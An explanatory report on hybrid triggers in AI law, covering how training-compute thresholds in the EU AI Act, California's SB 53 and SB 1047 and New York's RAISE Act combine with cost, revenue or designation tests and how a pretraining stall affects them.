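# Hybrid triggers in AI law: training compute combined with cost, revenue, spending or capability designation

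## What a legal trigger is and how several tests are combined

Laws on advanced AI place safety duties on a small number of developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company whose model falls into the strictest class must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the large-scale risks it finds and report serious incidents. A trigger is the legal test that determines which models or developers such duties apply to. Most triggers start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A hybrid trigger combines training compute with at least one other kind of test, such as training cost, the company's revenue, its spending on development, or a regulator's decision that a particular model belongs under the stricter rules. By August 2026, three US states and the EU had statutes for the most capable general-purpose models,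 according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). All of these statutes use training compute.

Lawmakers chose compute when developers were improving their models mainly by expanding the largest stage of training. If that stage stopped growing, the compute count could stay flat while models became more capable by other means. Whether an added test would make up for this depends on what it measures and how the drafters combined it with the compute test.

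### Why lawmakers use a proxy

Legislatures worried about dangerous models seldom just require the developers of those models to take care. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why technology laws fail to achieve their goals, explains why with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Speed is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. A rule built on a proxy is overinclusive where it covers harmless cases and underinclusive where it misses harmful ones, and nearly every such rule is both to some degree.

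Testing directly for danger is harder with AI than with driving. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that such properties would tend to emerge during training, when developers can least easily see them, and that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for any. Ball and Ramakrishnan use these points to argue for triggers based on the company, but the same points support almost any kind of proxy.

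The case for compute as that proxy rests on a chain of correlations set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability. Greater capability means more harm if someone misuses the model, and more people relying on it if it fails. These correlations are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some would drop them, and some would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

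Proxies can also become outdated. In 1991 US export rules defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government kept raising the figure, which had reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no figure would have worked. The metric stayed in the rules until 2006, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts. Regulators can update an old number fairly easily, but a metric is much harder to fix once people have found another way to get the same result.

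### Where the computation goes

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer on numbers with a decimal point. Legal thresholds apply to the total FLOP over a whole training process, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 530,000 of those chips a week.

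Developers use this computation in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that reinforcement learning taught models to solve science problems and write code, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

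In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pretraining compute in the usual case, and they advised regulators not to count it. That advice is harder to defend now, because a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported outside estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model, including any reasoning it does before it answers. It became a legal problem when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to compute, so its ability depends partly on how much inference compute the user or operator uses. A count of training operations doesn't include that compute.

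Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model takes on much of the stronger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

### What a test can look at, and when

Some tests are based on a model's training compute, training cost, evaluation scores or number of users, and others on the company's revenue, headcount or research spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, divides the options into four categories: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model, and its impact on the public. The report classes training compute as a cost.

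Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that applies to models has to say when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company test avoids this problem because nothing legally important depends on whether a model counts as new. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

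Bommasani and colleagues are warier of using company size. They note that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a highly influential model, that Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount, and that a general measure of size could cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Their objection is to generic business measures, whereas the $1 billion test counts only AI spending, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A developer that builds a strong model on a small budget could still fall outside both kinds of test.

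Tests also differ in when anyone can know the result, which Bommasani and colleagues call determination time. A developer estimates training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for the chips. The previous year's revenue is also known by then. Evaluation results are available only once a model exists, and the number of users only after release. This timing limits which duties a test can support, because a law can hardly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns a year later that the law applied.

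### What makes a threshold a good one

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a test should first fit the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, the test should measure the size of the business. If they fear misuse, it should use evaluations of the relevant capabilities, and if they fear large-scale disruption, it should measure how widely people have adopted the model. Bommasani and colleagues then consider determination time, whether there is an agreed way to measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the answer. They cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to "widespread null compliance".

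Compute can be known early and measured fairly well, but outsiders can verify it mostly in principle. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage of compute that firms renting out computing power could confirm a developer's usage without seeing the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

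Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and identifies developers to examine more closely. They find evaluation results and real-world impact more promising, but nobody has settled which evaluations to trust, and a developer that releases a model openly may not know who uses it. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric itself as well as adjust its value, as was necessary with the supercomputer rules.

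In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make similar points about deciding which companies should undergo independent safety audits. They suggest that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are common in regulation because officials can administer them easily and companies can predict the outcome. Proxies can also become less accurate, as pretraining compute has now that reinforcement learning and inference matter more. Brundage and colleagues also consider whether a regulator would rather make false positives, which burden low-risk companies, or false negatives, which leave dangerous companies with too little scrutiny. Letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions is one way to reduce both, though Brundage and colleagues expect some errors under any design.

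The best reason for a hybrid trigger is that these criteria conflict. The quantities most closely tied to danger become known late and experts dispute them, while those a developer can count early are less closely tied to it. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with evaluations to find the most capable models, or with the number of users to find the most widely used.

### Both tests, a gate and a tier, or either test

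Drafters have joined a compute test to another test in three ways.

- Both tests required: SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.
- A gate and a tier: SB 53, which California later enacted, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and adds stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue.
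- Either test sufficient: the EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs in its stricter class, and the Commission can also place a model there on other grounds.

If a law adds a second test to a compute test and requires models to meet both, it will cover the same models as before or fewer. If meeting either test is enough, it will cover the same models or more. This assumes that the compute threshold stays the same. A legislature that lowered the threshold while adding a revenue requirement could cover more developers than before.

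In SB 1047, a second requirement narrowed the compute trigger. Critics expected falling chip prices to bring more and more ordinary models past 10^26 operations, so the bill's drafters added a cost test. This addressed overinclusion, but it could not bring in a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, because a model had to pass both tests to be covered.

When a law uses a compute threshold as a gate and a revenue test as a tier, a developer that passes the compute threshold owes the basic duties, and one that also passes the revenue test owes the added duties. The strictest duties therefore apply only to developers that pass both tests, just as they would if the law required both from the start. A company with enormous revenue but no model above the compute threshold owes neither set of duties.

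Only a law that applies when a model meets either test can cover models that the compute test misses, but it also includes the false positives of both tests. Brundage and colleagues consider a version in which meeting any one of several thresholds is enough, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific dangers, because a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall.

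### Four kinds of pretraining stall

A pretraining stall is a period in which developers stop increasing pretraining compute, whether or not capability keeps rising by other means. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that the era of ever-larger pretraining was ending, and warned of serious consequences for regulations that assumed it would continue. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that a standard measure of loss on OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss can fall through better methods as well as more computation, so this does not prove that pretraining compute is growing, but it shows that pretraining is still improving quickly. As of late 2026, a stall is hypothetical, and it could take at least four forms.

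Growth in capability may shift to post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Whether a compute test captures this growth depends on which compute the law counts. An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, whereas Heim and Koessler advise counting only pretraining.

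Growth may instead move to inference, which even a complete count of training operations would miss. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some recent models keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they used on any single task in training, which makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who can run only a modest amount of computation may never see what the model can do with far more.

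Developers may also reach a given capability with less compute, through distillation or better algorithms. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard dataset fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Cheaper chips and better methods both contributed. A dangerous model can therefore fall below a compute threshold that an equally capable earlier model exceeded, and its developer may be much smaller than the earlier model's.

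Capability may also level off. A fixed compute threshold would then remain meaningful for longer, though more developers would cross it as chips got cheaper. The effect on tests that compare each model with the best available is harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, and expect a slowdown to leave very few in scope, because a year's progress would then cover only a narrow range of scores. That seems right at the start of a plateau, but if the plateau lasted, competitors would catch up and more systems would fall within that range.

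## The training-compute test and what a pretraining stall does to it

Developers usually estimate a model's training compute, C, with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four.

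Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and by 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing used for AI models. The model's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than 40 percent of California's 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

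The formula works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it learns from, and a formula based on a fixed body of data leaves out that computation. A developer can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon data center at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 percent of top speed the site would pass 10^25 operations in ten hours and 10^26 in about four days.

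Outsiders often have neither set of numbers, because developers seldom publish them. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

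### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from, and what they count

President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023 as a threshold for reporting to the government. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had used that much computation, so the reporting rule was in effect about future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53 later that year, and other states copied the figure.

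The EU chose a figure ten times lower, above which its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The best-known model of the day was therefore already above the EU figure, while the American figure was almost five times the compute used to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes proposals by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The European Commission can amend the EU figure, whereas SB 53 provides only for an annual reassessment.

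Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which operations the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold, but if the law counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the model would fall below it. The EU recital mentioned earlier is also broad, and it expressly includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes.

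SB 53 also covers developers that have only begun training, if they intend to use enough computation to pass the threshold, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". This definition seems to leave out a company that adds a modest amount of training to another developer's very large model, although the wording on modifications leaves some room for argument.

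Some computation that contributes to a model falls outside these definitions, or may fall outside them. Developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI compared spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of their spending on research computing. SB 53 does not list experiments. It is also unclear how to count compute for a small model trained on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The EU counts the compute used to generate the synthetic data, but that does not settle whether to include the large model's training, and the totals with and without it can differ by orders of magnitude.

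### How many models have crossed the thresholds

At least one model had crossed 10^26 by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. It is the first model that Epoch AI places above the line, at 4.6 × 10^26. Some explainers still say that no model has crossed it, which was true in October 2023.

The same Epoch list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. Apart from Grok 3, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate above 10^26. Epoch labels that estimate speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true figure could be above or below 10^26. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

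For later years there are only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in investment, chip performance and the number of developers near the front. It covered only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, and came to these totals above 10^26:

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
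| Median: trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch counts each new pretraining run once, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as a single entry. A regulator that treated each post-trained version as a new model would count more. For the EU's lower threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Either way, a threshold that lawmakers set with a handful of systems in mind will soon cover many more unless they raise it.

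### Whether pretraining has stalled

OpenAI has already had something close to a pretraining stall. It had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

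Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute than pretraining. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which developers began using around September 2024, let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance, though Epoch stresses that this figure is rough and varies with the benchmark. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI did not have time to run the additional experiments and gather the specialized data needed to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model.

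SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI's own data fit this account fairly well. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on internal code it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5.

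Then the improvement resumed. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI reported, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity itself fell by roughly 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second. Anthropic's pretraining loss has also kept falling, according to the curve Kaplan published in December. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining never stopped producing gains and that reinforcement learning had just drawn most of the attention.

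The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape partly reflects how OpenAI took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts it. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the published scores may not correct for that. Neither point seems enough to account for such a large change in 2026.

The chart doesn't show how much computation OpenAI used. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP, but OpenAI has not published one. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that more compute and better methods both contributed. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then combined two years of accumulated research with a large stock of unused computing power. The commenter offers this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is definitely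 true.

Public figures do not show whether the largest training runs are still growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the largest run it knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Grok 3. Either the biggest runs stopped growing or companies stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate them, and the second seems more likely given the loss data. The hardware for larger runs exists. The New Carlisle site could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in three months at the same 40 percent of top speed.

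So pretraining had not stalled as of December 2026. There is good evidence that it is producing better models again, but the evidence that pretraining compute is growing is mostly indirect. That growth could still slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when waiting for better chips and methods becomes more attractive than training for longer. Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once.

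The share of compute that goes to post-training is also uncertain. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the frontier labs. Its clearest example is a specialized product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it had spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. This is weak evidence about the largest general models, whose developers don't publish their ratio of post-training to pretraining compute.

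Models kept getting more capable during this period. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were arriving and while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. In November 2026 METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and Denain work, estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

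People disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR thinks most of it probably comes from AI helping with the research, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. The two labs each show a single doubling, at different times, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first. Both explanations are a problem for a compute threshold, because capability can speed up for reasons that a count of operations does not measure.

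Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing downloadable reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models (range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading labs' closed models. If it does, freezing pretraining quality would still leave capability growing at about half speed. Freezing only pretraining *compute* would slow it less, since better data and methods could keep improving the base models.

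### The case for a first filter and the case against it

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024. Heim and Koessler defended them as a first filter because compute is known early, costs almost nothing to measure compared with a safety evaluation, and lets small developers tell at once that the law does not apply to them. They wanted the threshold to pick out models for closer examination and opposed using it alone to decide what precautions a developer should take. Such a filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided that wrongly included models face only light requirements and few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

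According to *Beyond Training*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that more compute does not always mean more risk. In her view, the relationship between the two changes as methods improve, and it does not account for what people do to get more out of a model after training. A threshold chosen from past models would therefore be a poor guide to future ones.

Heim and Koessler conceded that training compute was a crude proxy, so they and Hooker disagree over how quickly it would become unreliable. The evidence so far favors Hooker, because the models trained with the most compute were often not the most capable. GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 and was the weaker model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, even while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

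Other parts of the defence still hold. Developers can still estimate compute in advance, and nobody has found another measure that costs as little and is available as early. A company that trains with 10^26 operations also still has a very large computing budget, which is some evidence that it deserves scrutiny. But the assumption that few dangerous models would fall below the threshold has weakened, and how much this matters depends on the kind of stall.

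### The compute test in each kind of stall

When growth moves to post-training, a broad count like SB 53's will eventually reflect the shift, but with a delay. In Epoch's rough numbers, a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 of post-training has a total of 101. If better post-training methods allow the same performance with 10 units of pretraining and 1 of post-training, the total falls to 11. A model as good as one that used 10^26 operations could then use about 1.1 × 10^25, slightly over the EU threshold and far below California's.

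OpenAI's history suggests this is a realistic worry. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A reasoning model built on it would have needed more than 6 × 10^25 operations of post-training to pass 10^26, over one and a half times the original run. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but some of the best models of 2024 and 2025 would quite possibly have fallen below SB 53's threshold if the law had applied to them.

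The delay should be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase would then raise total training compute more than fivefold. Epoch therefore expected growth in total training compute to resume, and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 would use more than GPT-4.5. A law that counts only pretraining would miss this growth from post-training, which is the best reason to prefer the broad count now.

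**Growth moves to inference.** *Beyond Training* describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list several ways for a developer to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. Fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a trained model all involve some further training, but running the finished model for much longer need not. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. That is below even the EU threshold, by a factor of ten. How much training compute can be replaced by inference compute varies greatly between tasks.

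Developers increasingly use inference to make training data, for example by having a model attempt thousands of problems and training on the successful attempts. If a law counts the computation used for synthetic data or reinforcement learning, the training total includes this inference. It does not include the computation customers buy after release, and neither the developer nor a regulator can know that amount in advance.

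**Developers need less compute to get the same result.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it about 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations and fairly easy tests, so the numbers may not carry over to models trained with ten million times as much compute.

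*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-AI company Magic, provides a bigger and more recent example. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute as that, which predicted text better than every open base model it compared. That run used on the order of 10^24 operations, well under both thresholds. Magic compared base models on prediction, before any post-training, so this does not show that its system would match a finished frontier model at dangerous tasks. But a small company can evidently now get pretraining results for which others used far more compute, and a compute test would not cover that company.

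Distillation makes the problem worse because it lets a developer improve a smaller model using a stronger model's outputs, without discovering a better method. The Center for Data Innovation also points to techniques that shrink an existing model directly, such as storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them, and concludes that models with identical capabilities may come under different rules. Copying and independent progress have together kept trailing developers close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, but also many older, weaker ones that took just as much compute.

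**If capability levels off,** a fixed threshold stays meaningful for longer, but the number of models above it keeps growing. The conservative scenario in Epoch AI's projections comes close to this kind of stall. AI progress disappoints, investment in the largest clusters levels off, and only about three models a year come near the largest training run. Even in that scenario, 61 notable models pass 10^26 by 2030. A regulator that wanted to concentrate on a few developers would need another way to choose them.

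## Training-cost tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

Legislators can limit a law to a few developers by covering only models that are expensive to train as well as large. California's legislature tried this in SB 1047, and New York's tried it in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both bills set the threshold at $100 million in computing costs. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York dropped its cost test in March 2026 when it adopted California's later definitions, which use revenue.

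### SB 1047's test

The first version of SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well, regardless of training cost. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics objected to both criteria and feared that the performance clause would gradually bring in smaller models. In mid-2024 Wiener removed that clause and added the cost requirement. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

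The change replaced the bill's two alternative tests, one of them based on capability, with two resource tests, both of which a model had to pass to be covered.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess that cost using average market prices for cloud computing on the day training started, so a fall in prices during the run would not have changed whether the model was covered. The date mattered because a developer had to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol in place before training, and needed to know by then whether the law applied.

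A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model created a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative". Oddly, the clause on these lightly fine-tuned copies also included the $10 million minimum, so under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

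Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds from January 2027, but not the dollar thresholds, which were to rise each year with California consumer prices. If the agency had lowered the main compute threshold to 10^25 operations to reach more efficiently trained models, the bill would still have covered only those that cost $100 million to train.

### What 10^26 operations cost

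The cost of a training run follows from four numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × hourly price

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Dividing the number of operations by the speed reached gives chip-seconds, and dividing those by 3,600 gives chip-hours.

An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have long used for training. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million and meets SB 1047's cost test, but at prices below about $1.42 it costs less than $100 million and does not meet the test.

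Newer chips finish the run in fewer hours. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same format, so the run takes about 31 million chip-hours and reaches $100 million at a price of $3.24 an hour. At an illustrative price of $4 the run would cost $123 million, and at $3 it would cost $93 million. The run would cost the same on either chip if a B200 rented for about 2.3 times as much as an H100.

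The cost also depends on the number format. Both chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and SB 1047 counted all operations equally, whatever their precision. In principle, a developer that could do all its training in 8-bit would roughly halve the cost of reaching 10^26 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations cost close to the $100 million threshold even when Wiener proposed it. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the amendment, cites rough estimates from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. The bill referred only to the average market price of cloud computing and did not specify a chip, so the same model could have fallen above or below the threshold depending on which chip the developer priced.

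### How cheaper computing shrinks coverage

With H100 chips at 40 percent utilization, the two requirements combine as follows:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute needed to pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |

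While computing is expensive, the cost test excludes no models, because every model above the 10^26 compute threshold also meets it. Once the price falls below $1.42, the cost test alone determines which models are covered, and *SB 1047 Is Weakened* concludes that "[e]ffectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead."

Suppose two companies train identical models with 1.2 × 10^26 operations each. The first starts when an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so its run costs $168 million and the law covers its model. The second starts after the price has fallen to $1.10, so its run costs $93 million and the law does not cover its identical model. Indexing the $100 million threshold to inflation would have widened this gap, since consumer prices usually rise while the price of computing falls. Ten years of 3 percent inflation would have raised the threshold to about $134 million.

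How much this matters depends on whether developers keep spending more. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* predicted that they would, so anyone training on a $100 million budget in 2026 would be behind larger models already under the law. A commenter called Akash preferred "mildly weakened" because dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the largest models, and the bill still covered the companies building those. Another commenter reasoned that if money converts into capability at all efficiently, the first hazardous model will probably be very expensive, and governments would have time to respond before $100 million could buy the same capability. This commenter worried about hazardous models arriving very soon or after a sudden jump in algorithms, but both seemed fairly unlikely.

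The largest training runs cost far more than the threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, the formula gives a cost of about $700 million for Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would fall below the threshold only if the price dropped below 29 cents per H100-hour.

But this defence assumes that training runs keep growing. If the leading developers held their training compute at 2 × 10^26 while chips got cheaper, each new model would cost less to train than the last. Once chip time fell to about 71 cents an hour, every new model would fall outside the law, including models more capable than those already covered. The compute test alone would still cover them all. In that case the added cost test makes the trigger worse, and it does so faster if developers also find ways to train with less computation.

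### The case for a cost test, and Newsom's objection

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted above all to reassure small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page in favour of the bill, said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or nothing new to do. According to Transformer's account of the town hall, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, described the targets as a very small number of companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models". A dollar figure makes this reassurance easy to understand, whereas few founders or legislators have a feel for 10^26 operations. It also fits the duties reasonably well, because a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford to write a safety protocol.

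Bommasani and colleagues consider training compute probably the best of the available cost measures, partly because monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers. One company may rent chips at the list price, while another has a long-term discount and a third designs its own. SB 1047 partly addressed this by using market prices instead of each developer's actual spending, so a company could not fall below the threshold by getting its chips cheaply. However, the resulting figure may be far from what any developer paid.

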